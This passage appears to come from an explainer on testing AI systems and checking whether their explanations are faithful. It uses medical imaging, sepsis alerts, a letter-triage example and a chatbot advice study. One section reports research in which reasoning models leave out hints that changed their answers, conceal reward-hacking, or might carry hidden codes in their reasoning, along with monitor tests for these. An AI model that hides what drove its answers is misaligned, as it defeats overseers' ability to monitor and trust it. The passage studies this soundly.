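To test the suspicion, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the score on the two hospitals' images rose to 0.899. The score on Indiana's images fell to 0.641, so a buyer who saw only the internal scores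 would have chosen the model that did worse on Indiana's images.

Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to an output, then showed that a network could recognise the hospital from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

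Explanations helped less here than in the asthma case. Testing on the Indiana images revealed the drop in performance, and the experiment with different pneumonia rates gave the best evidence of its cause. The heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they do not show what the pneumonia model used. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the model's score on that data could be anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.89.

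### Writing on the image

Researchers still find models that respond to marks on X-rays. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on top of an existing medical image model. Its accuracy averaged 88.6% across the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly, but in a second, more varied collection it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the images from people who did not have it. The researchers used a method that explains why a model treats two images as similar, and the results pointed to writing on the X-rays. Unlike the breakdown of errors, this method did not need information about where the images came from.

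In the same study, researchers tested such leads by altering the images. A general image model seemed to recognise garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Explanations also showed that a program for spotting manufacturing defects relied on fine pixel detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the images, which smooths out that detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

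*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) does not take that last step. It examines the 144 attention heads of an image model, which control how much weight the model gives to each part of a picture. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice the weight of the centre. When the researchers painted over the text, the head's weight on the lungs rose by half in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to text.

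Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched the head off in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the rest. With three suspect heads off, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other components carry the same information, and that tests of a model's outputs cannot detect the problem. But the more reassuring conclusion that the diagnoses do not depend on the text fits the results equally well. A hospital could check by painting over the text and counting how many diagnoses change.

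### What each kind of explanation can support

When a model is simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or the pneumonia model's graphs, the model is its own explanation. A tester can check all of it, including how it would handle letters that no test set contains. This is harder with larger models. Caruana and colleagues built a second model that used almost 4,000 facts about each patient to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It was too large for anyone to read in full, so they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

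Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a share of one output, shown for example as a heat map over an image or a list of weighted words from a letter. It supports the claim that a particular word or region contributed to the score in that one case, compared with some baseline. Attributions for many letters can show which features come up often and should be tested.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. This establishes only what the model does at one other point. She will probably assume that $15,000 would be enough too, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34,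 but neither follows. A complicated model can approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000. The paper proposes that providers add a card to each explanation stating the limits within which it holds. One sample card, based on German credit data, states that the advice is valid only if the applicant does not open a checking account.

Language models can also write out their reasoning. If the letter system writes that a letter is urgent because the tenant lives on an estate with many evictions, the tester learns of the postcode problem from one sentence. But the reasoning is more text from the same model, and it may omit something that affected the mark or include something that did not. It is best used as a source of hypotheses, which the tester can check by deleting the stated reason from the letter, running it again and seeing whether the mark changes.

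Researchers who study a model's internal workings try to find out what information it represents and which of that information affects its output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a model can represent information without using it. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. To test whether the score depends on gender, a researcher changes the representation of gender inside the model and checks whether the score changes.

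*PhysioTRACE* (2026) audited two models that process electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, using 8,888 recordings from two devices. On one device 82% of the recordings were normal, and on the other 29%, so knowing the device helps predict whether a recording is normal. The device was easier to identify from the first model's internal representations than from the second's (AUC 0.96 against 0.90), but the second model relied on it more. A tester who ranked the models by how clearly they represented the device would have wrongly judged the first to be the greater risk.

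### Shapley values and the postcode

One of the most popular attribution methods, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games with several players. The idea is to add the features one at a time, record how much each raises the score when it joins, and average over every possible order. For a feature *i* among *n* features, the Shapley value is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

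The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

For example, a letter from the estate contains the word "eviction". On a scale from 0 to 1, the system gives it 0.10 with neither the word nor the postcode, 0.50 with the word alone, 0.40 with the postcode alone and 0.90 with both. These two features can be added in either order.

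| Order | The word adds | The postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Word first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Postcode first | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the full score of 0.90 and the starting score of 0.10. This property makes Shapley values attractive, but it also makes them easy to misread. The postcode's share is 0.35, yet removing the postcode from this letter lowers the score by 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50. The two figures differ because the word and the postcode together add 0.10 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits that extra 0.10 equally between them.

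In one example, Günther and colleagues use a model that predicts heart disease to show how far such interactions can mislead. The Shapley values for age are higher for older patients, but the predicted risk for the patient in the example falls with age, because changing the age also changes the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. A doctor would naturally conclude from the Shapley values that the predicted risk rises with age. The shares can be read as the effects of single features only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of terms that each contain one feature. The letter system is not additive, as the extra 0.10 shows.

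The starting score also depends on the choice of comparison letters. A real letter always has a postcode, so the score "without the postcode" has to be something like the average score with postcodes from other letters. If many of those letters come from the same estate, the postcode will seem to matter less.

A share of 0.35 does not prove that the system is faulty, since the postcode may be a useful sign of urgency for as long as the evictions last. It does give the tester several things to do:

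1. Replace the postcode in a few hundred letters with others from the district, run them again and count how many marks change.
2. Calculate recall separately for urgent letters from this postcode and from everywhere else.
3. Ask caseworkers why so many urgent letters came from there, and whether that will continue.
4. Test the system on letters from a later month or from another office.

The marks can matter more than the scores. The system's reliance on the postcode causes a different problem at each cut-off. The office tested the system at a cut-off of 30, or 0.30 on this scale. At that setting, the postcode's score of 0.40 is enough by itself to flag a letter, so a change-of-address form from the estate may go to a caseworker the same day, which wastes the caseworker's time. At the provider's standard cut-off of 60, a letter about an eviction outside the estate scores 0.50 and joins the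 slow queue, which harms the tenant.

If the results are bad, the provider can retrain the system without postcodes. Retraining produces a different system, which needs its own test. The tester should check whether the new system relies on street names instead.

### Whether strong testing makes explanation unnecessary

Some people who write about medical AI argue that a well-tested system doesn't need an explanation. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends readable models, quotes the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice". There are good examples in the history of medicine to support this charge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that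 it didn't. If theories that sound right are so often wrong, a hospital that gives up accuracy to get an explanation may harm patients and gain little.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) object that a tool that explains an opaque model is usually another algorithm. Its users see an appealing heat map or decision tree, but they have no better grounds for believing the tool than for believing the model. They would instead base trust in the model on evidence from outside the algorithm that the model is reliable, a position Durán and Jongsma call computational reliabilism. In their view, such evidence justifies a doctor in believing the result but not, by itself, in acting on it, because the doctor still has to consider what is desirable for the patient.

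This last step drew replies. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, acknowledge that their critics worried most about whether reliabilism can serve as an alternative to transparency. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues more practically that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. That is a good argument about adoption, but clinicians' preferences are not evidence that a system works.

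The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposing side in her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, arguing for interpretable models instead. A readable model needs no second algorithm to explain it, so Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation tools supports Rudin's conclusion as well as their own. The pneumonia study also supports her position, since its readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones in the comparison. But that model worked from 46 named facts. X-rays and letters consist of thousands of pixels or words, and a readable model may lose more accuracy on them. If the opaque letter system catches 190 urgent letters a month and a readable one catches 184, six more people a month would have to wait up to two weeks.

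Defenders of testing and defenders of explanations can both cite the asthma case. The 1990s team used the wrong test, because it measured deaths under the usual care when the model's purpose was to decide who could safely go home. A trial of the model in that role would have exposed the fault, but only by sending asthma patients home, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk. The X-ray study supports testing, since images from one more hospital revealed the problem cheaply and safely.

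So the need for an explanation seems to depend on what can be tested. Where people can safely test a system on cases like those it will meet, and repeat the test as conditions change, strong results can justify using it without much explanation. Explanation matters more where a realistic test would hurt people, or where the future will differ from all existing data. For example, the benefits office can test its system on each month's post, but it has no letters yet from the year after the evictions end.

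Later work has narrowed the disagreement a little. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and Shapley values can be uninformative about complicated models, but become informative when the provider can guarantee that they are stable for similar cases. This partly answers Durán and Jongsma, because the provider has to check the explanation before anyone relies on it. The paper leaves user studies to future work, so it is still unknown whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. Fel and colleagues go further and use a model's internal representations to train it not to rely on a chosen feature. They tried this on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, so the model could not learn from the training labels whether to use the bird or the background. The trained models reached the highest possible accuracy even on the hardest group of test images.

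### The explanation owed to the person affected

A person harmed by a decision may have a right to an explanation, however well the system does in tests. Article 86 of the AI Act gives this right when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

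The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Günther and colleagues note that the General Data Protection Regulation separately requires some form of explanation for decisions made solely by automated means, a requirement the Court of Justice addressed in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

Article 86 may not cover the letter system, which only sorts post. But suppose the office also used a high-risk system to help decide whose payments to stop. The office could tell a tenant that the system found a difference between the income she declared and her employer's records, and that a caseworker confirmed it and stopped the payment. She could then check and contest the figures without needing Shapley values.

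That explanation is weak evidence about the system as a whole, and she could not learn what happened in her case from a test result of 98% recall. The office therefore needs both the explanation and the test.

Explanations given to individuals can help testers. If 30 tenants in one month trace their stopped payments to the same employer's faulty records, the office has found a weakness it can test for in everyone else's claims.

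## Checking whether an explanation is accurate and useful

The explanation that the postcode contributed 0.35 to a letter's urgency score is a claim about the system and can be wrong. It needs checking for faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. If caseworkers will read the explanation, the office also needs to check whether they make better decisions with it than without it. Both checks are needed because a perfectly faithful list of 4,000 weights may help nobody, and a wrong explanation can by luck make a caseworker reread a letter that needed it.

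Checking that an explanation looks sensible doesn't test whether it is accurate or useful. A doctor will probably approve of a heat map that highlights the lungs, because that is where a doctor would look, even if the model relied on the metal token in the corner of the image.

### Whether the explanation depends on the model

Everything a neural network has learned from its data is in its weights, so an explanation of the network should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tester makes a heat map with the trained model, replaces the weights with random numbers, and makes a new map for the same image. The tester can randomise all the weights at once, randomise them layer by layer, or randomise only one layer. If the two maps look alike, the first one did not show what the model had learned.

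In another version of the test, the tester trains a second model on the same examples with shuffled labels, then compares its maps with those of the original. For the letter system, the second model would be trained on letters marked urgent or ordinary at random. If the explanation tool still highlights "eviction", it is probably picking out a word that any reader would notice.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data, although both methods did well on other measures of quality. A program that traced the outlines of objects would have the same fault, and its pictures would also look convincing.

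*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, showing that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure on one dataset is therefore a warning about using the method on similar data, but may not rule it out for other data. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a tool that reversed the true order of importance would also pass if its maps changed with the model's weights.

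### Changing the feature and running the system again

A more direct check is to remove a feature that the explanation names and measure how the score changes. The letter from the estate scored 0.90, but only 0.40 without the word "eviction" and 0.50 without the postcode. Its Shapley values therefore rank the two features correctly but slightly understate the effect of removing either one.

A test on one letter proves little, so the tester repeats it on a few hundred and compares the results with those from deleting random words. If deleting the top-ranked word changes the mark on 120 of 200 letters, and deleting a random word changes it on 10, the explanations are identifying words that affect the mark. If the figures were 15 and 10, the explanations would be hardly better than picking words at random.

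Deleting words to test whether they matter can also mislead. A letter may contain both "eviction" and "bailiffs" when the system needs only one of them. Deleting either word alone then has no effect, so both look unimportant. Deleting both shows that the system relies on having at least one. A letter with its postcode deleted is also unlike anything in the training data, so the system may react to the gap itself. Replacing the postcode with a real one from elsewhere in the district avoids this.

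Testers can also run two explanation methods on the same letters. If the methods disagree about the postcode, at least one is poorly suited to the tester's question. Testers learn less from agreement, because similar methods share weaknesses.

Some disagreement is unavoidable when features occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose "eviction" and "landlord" nearly always appear in the same letters. One version of the system may rely more on "eviction", and an equally accurate version may rely more on "landlord". A faithful ranking would put a different word first for each version, so it would not be stable. Only leaving the two words unranked avoids this conflict, and that makes the ranking incomplete. So if "landlord" overtakes "eviction" after the provider retrains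 the system, the office should not assume that anything important has changed. It can treat the two words as one feature and test them together.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, nor does a zero imply that the feature makes no difference. People often draw both conclusions.

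The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first, completeness, requires the features' shares to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases. The second, linearity, requires that if the model is a plain sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the share it would have had alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks.

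The theorem treats the reader of an explanation as someone choosing between two possibilities, for example that the score rises with a feature near this case or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the reader's guaranteed rates of being right when one possibility or the other is true. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

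For example, suppose a system scores letters only by months of unpaid rent, and gives 0.60 to a letter that mentions three months. Completeness requires the feature's share to equal 0.60 minus the average score of the comparison letters. If that average is also 0.60, the share is zero, and a reader would conclude that the unpaid rent made no difference, even though the system might score a letter with two months of unpaid rent at 0.30. The reader wants to know how the system treats letters close to this one, but the share also depends on how it treats letters far from it. The proof generalises this by changing a model's behaviour far from the case, which can give the attribution any desired value without changing the model's behaviour nearby.

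The result concerns what a method can guarantee across all models of a certain richness, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood of a case did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the images. The image test was harsh because it assessed single pixels, which few doctors care about individually.

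The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. It also assumes features that can take more than a few values, so it does not strictly cover a feature such as whether a letter contains the word "eviction". It doesn't show that any particular attribution is wrong, and Shapley values can still be used for their original purpose of dividing up the difference between this score and the average.

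Testers still have a reliable alternative, which is to change the feature and run the model many times. In one of the paper's examples, a tester wants to know whether a model responds to ten pixels where a watermark appears. Under an assumption about how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would find a real dependence more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. At a tenth of a second per run, that takes 33 minutes. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so an office can use this method to check a suspicion about one postcode but not to check a whole letter.

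### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can check whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models six kinds of hint, including some that presented the answer as information the model was not supposed to have. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail do not indicate accuracy. When training rewarded models for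 exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4%) when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

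These numbers depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have counted more kinds of acknowledgement. When Young used a different procedure to classify the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim such as "90% faithful reasoning" unless the provider describes the hints and the judge.

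In a rougher keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the caseworker's screen at the benefits office shows only the final answer, the caseworker could often miss these signs.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to logically opposite questions and justify each answer with a different line of argument. Models trained to reason at length did this less but were still not entirely faithful.

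Testing with hints reveals only one kind of failure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) pairs each of three kinds with a test.

| How the reasoning misleads | What the tester does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer that was already fixed | Plants a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning leaves out the hint |
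| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words do not reflect the computation | Cuts or corrupts the reasoning | Performance does not fall as expected |
| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Rewords the reasoning and keeps its meaning | Performance falls |

Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) reports a full set of these tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less of it in its more powerful models.

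OpenAI's results have moved the other way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the first one's reasoning and tries to tell, for example, whether a hint or similar change influenced the answer. The second model did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, however, the second model still did worse with Astra even when the reasoning was long. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a tester needs to check both the reasoning and the final answer.

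### Whether an explanation helps predict the system

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, doubt that hint tests will remain very useful, because hints mislead newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. The method still produced findings with OpenAI's health questions. Mayne and colleagues propose a test that does not require misleading the model, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

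They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, for example a patient who may have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar person, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

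If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. They helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer. This suggests that models have a little information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

In 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

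The study covers choices between two options, mostly about data from tables, in settings where the models had no obvious reason to hide anything. Its observers were also models. In a similar experiment, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people as well as models to predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*). Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive.

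### Whether people decide better with it

Being able to predict a system's output is useful to a caseworker only if it helps her notice when the system is wrong. One way to test this is to deliberately give people a faulty system. Suppose a hospital asks its doctors to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Some doctors see predictions from an ordinary model, and others from a model that engineers have trained to over-report pneumonia in older patients. Half of each group also get heat maps that explain the predictions.

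Suppose the doctors are right in 70% of cases without AI, 74% with the ordinary model and 60% with the biased one. If adding heat maps to the biased model raises their accuracy only to 62%, the doctors regain two of the ten points they lost, and the heat maps do little to protect them from a bad model. This could easily happen, because a heat map shows where a model found its evidence, and a busy doctor may take a highlighted lung as confirmation.

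Another style of explanation might work better for the same doctors, so a result for one design is weak evidence about another. An office that wants to rely on explanations has to test its chosen design with its own staff.

Testers should include cases where the system is wrong and count them separately. For example, caseworkers might check 100 letters that the system marked ordinary, 20 of which are actually urgent.

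| | Urgent letters rescued (of 20) | Ordinary letters left alone (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| Mark and explanation | 6 | 78 | 84 |

The explanation raises overall accuracy by two points because the caseworkers overrule the system less often, but it also leaves four more urgent letters in the slow queue. The office would be right to switch explanations off for that reason, even though a provider could truthfully report that they improved decisions.

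### Cards that state the limits of an explanation

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that make the provider responsible for preventing misreadings. To make a card, the provider tests how the system behaves around the case and then uses the result to state plainly what the reader may and may not conclude.

The advice on their sample card for a refused loan is that the applicant increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). According to the card, saving more does no harm, her housing and other credits do not influence the prediction, and a change in her job or number of dependants may alter the decision. The card also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice.

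The card for a doctor who reads Shapley values is more technical. It takes the 50 most similar patients, changes one feature at a time, such as age, and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction around the Shapley values. If the band between them is narrow, the doctor can use the plot to see roughly how age affects the prediction. A wide band means the plot can't be used this way.

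For the letter from the estate, a card might read, "At the cut-off of 30, this letter stays urgent if either the word 'eviction' or the postcode is missing, and becomes ordinary only if both are." The card has to name the cut-off because this statement is false at the provider's standard cut-off of 60, where losing either one makes the letter ordinary. Günther and colleagues think providers could fill in such cards automatically from templates, but each explanation method and each kind of reader needs its own design. Because a card describes only the system, the caseworker can't use it to tell whether the letter is really urgent.

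### Deciding whether an explanation counts as evidence

Before an explanation goes into the file as evidence, the office can take these steps:

1. Write the explanation as a claim that a run of the system could contradict, such as "the postcode alone can decide whether this system marks a letter urgent".
2. If a tool produced the explanation, randomise the model's weights or shuffle the training labels, and discard the tool if its output hardly changes. The provider may have to do this, because the office cannot alter the model.
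3. Change the named feature to other realistic values in a few hundred letters, and compare the effect with that of changing features at random.
4. Repeat the check on new letters, and again whenever the provider changes the model or the cut-off.
5. If staff will act on the explanation, compare their decisions with and without it, and count separately the cases where the system is wrong.
6. Record the version, the settings and the kinds of letter for which the claim held.

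An explanation that fails at step 2 or 3 can stay on the list of ideas to investigate. One that passes may turn out to be unnecessary, because the test itself provides the evidence. If the office replaces the postcode in the 60 urgent letters from the estate and 9 of them lose their urgent mark, that count is evidence that the postcode affects the marking, and it would be just as good if the suspicion had come from a clerk instead of the explanation.

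## Testing with real users and after release

The larger benefits office wanted urgent letters to reach a caseworker within a day. The March test measured only whether the system flagged them. Suppose the office later finds that caseworkers open 80% of the correctly flagged urgent letters within a day. The share of urgent letters handled in time is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, or 152 of 200. The model still meets its specification, but 48 people wait too long, ten because the system missed their letters and 38 because caseworkers did not open their flagged letters in time.

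A better model would hardly help. If it flagged all 200 urgent letters and caseworkers still opened 80% of them in time, they would open 160, only eight more than now. The cause may be limited reading capacity. If the model flagged 50 letters a day and caseworkers could open only 40, always starting with the newest, they would open exactly 80% in time.

Having caseworkers open the highest-scoring letters first would achieve more. In March, 400 of the 1,000 flagged letters scored above 60, and 140 of those were urgent. The other 600 included 50 urgent letters. Caseworkers have time for 800 flagged letters a month, so they could open all 400 high-scoring letters and 400 of the rest. Even if they picked those 400 at random, they would find about 33 of the 50 urgent ones, which would bring the total opened in time to about 173 with the same model and staff. The office could not have learned this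 by running the model on old letters, because the problem is how caseworkers use the flags.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation (a test independent of the developer) of the model on close to 40,000 hospital stays.

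Epic reported an AUC of 76–83% for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team measured 63%, where 50% is no better than guessing, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that, at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

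Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. This figure is more relevant to the model's purpose because the other patients it caught were already getting treatment, so an alert could add little.

Singh attributed the gap between 63% and Epic's figures to the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh added that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had the same kind of fault.

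Results varied widely outside the Michigan hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside validations of this first version. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

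Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The second version was better at every site and every threshold. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first.

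The new version still needs local testing. Michigan had to set the alert score at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37 to catch the same share. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many more patients than it expected. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

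The 60% figure excludes some cases, much as the letter example excluded unreadable scans. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

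Hospital staff can learn from experience which alerts to ignore, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may use it for a medical decision only once. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to get help from one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

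The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy in naming a relevant condition fell by about 29 percentage points because the conversation did not lead the model to one, and by at least another 31 because participants did not include the model's suggestion in their answer. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. When choosing a course of action, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases on average, while their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

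The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also reacted differently to similar messages. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a participant who reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, which are warning signs of meningitis. GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room.

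Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. The models mostly passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

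The participants read about an illness they did not have. Real patients might describe their symptoms better than someone working from notes, or might panic and describe them worse, so the exact percentages may not carry over to them. But because participants were assigned at random, differences between people who use chatbots and people who don't are unlikely to explain the result.

### Results with newer models

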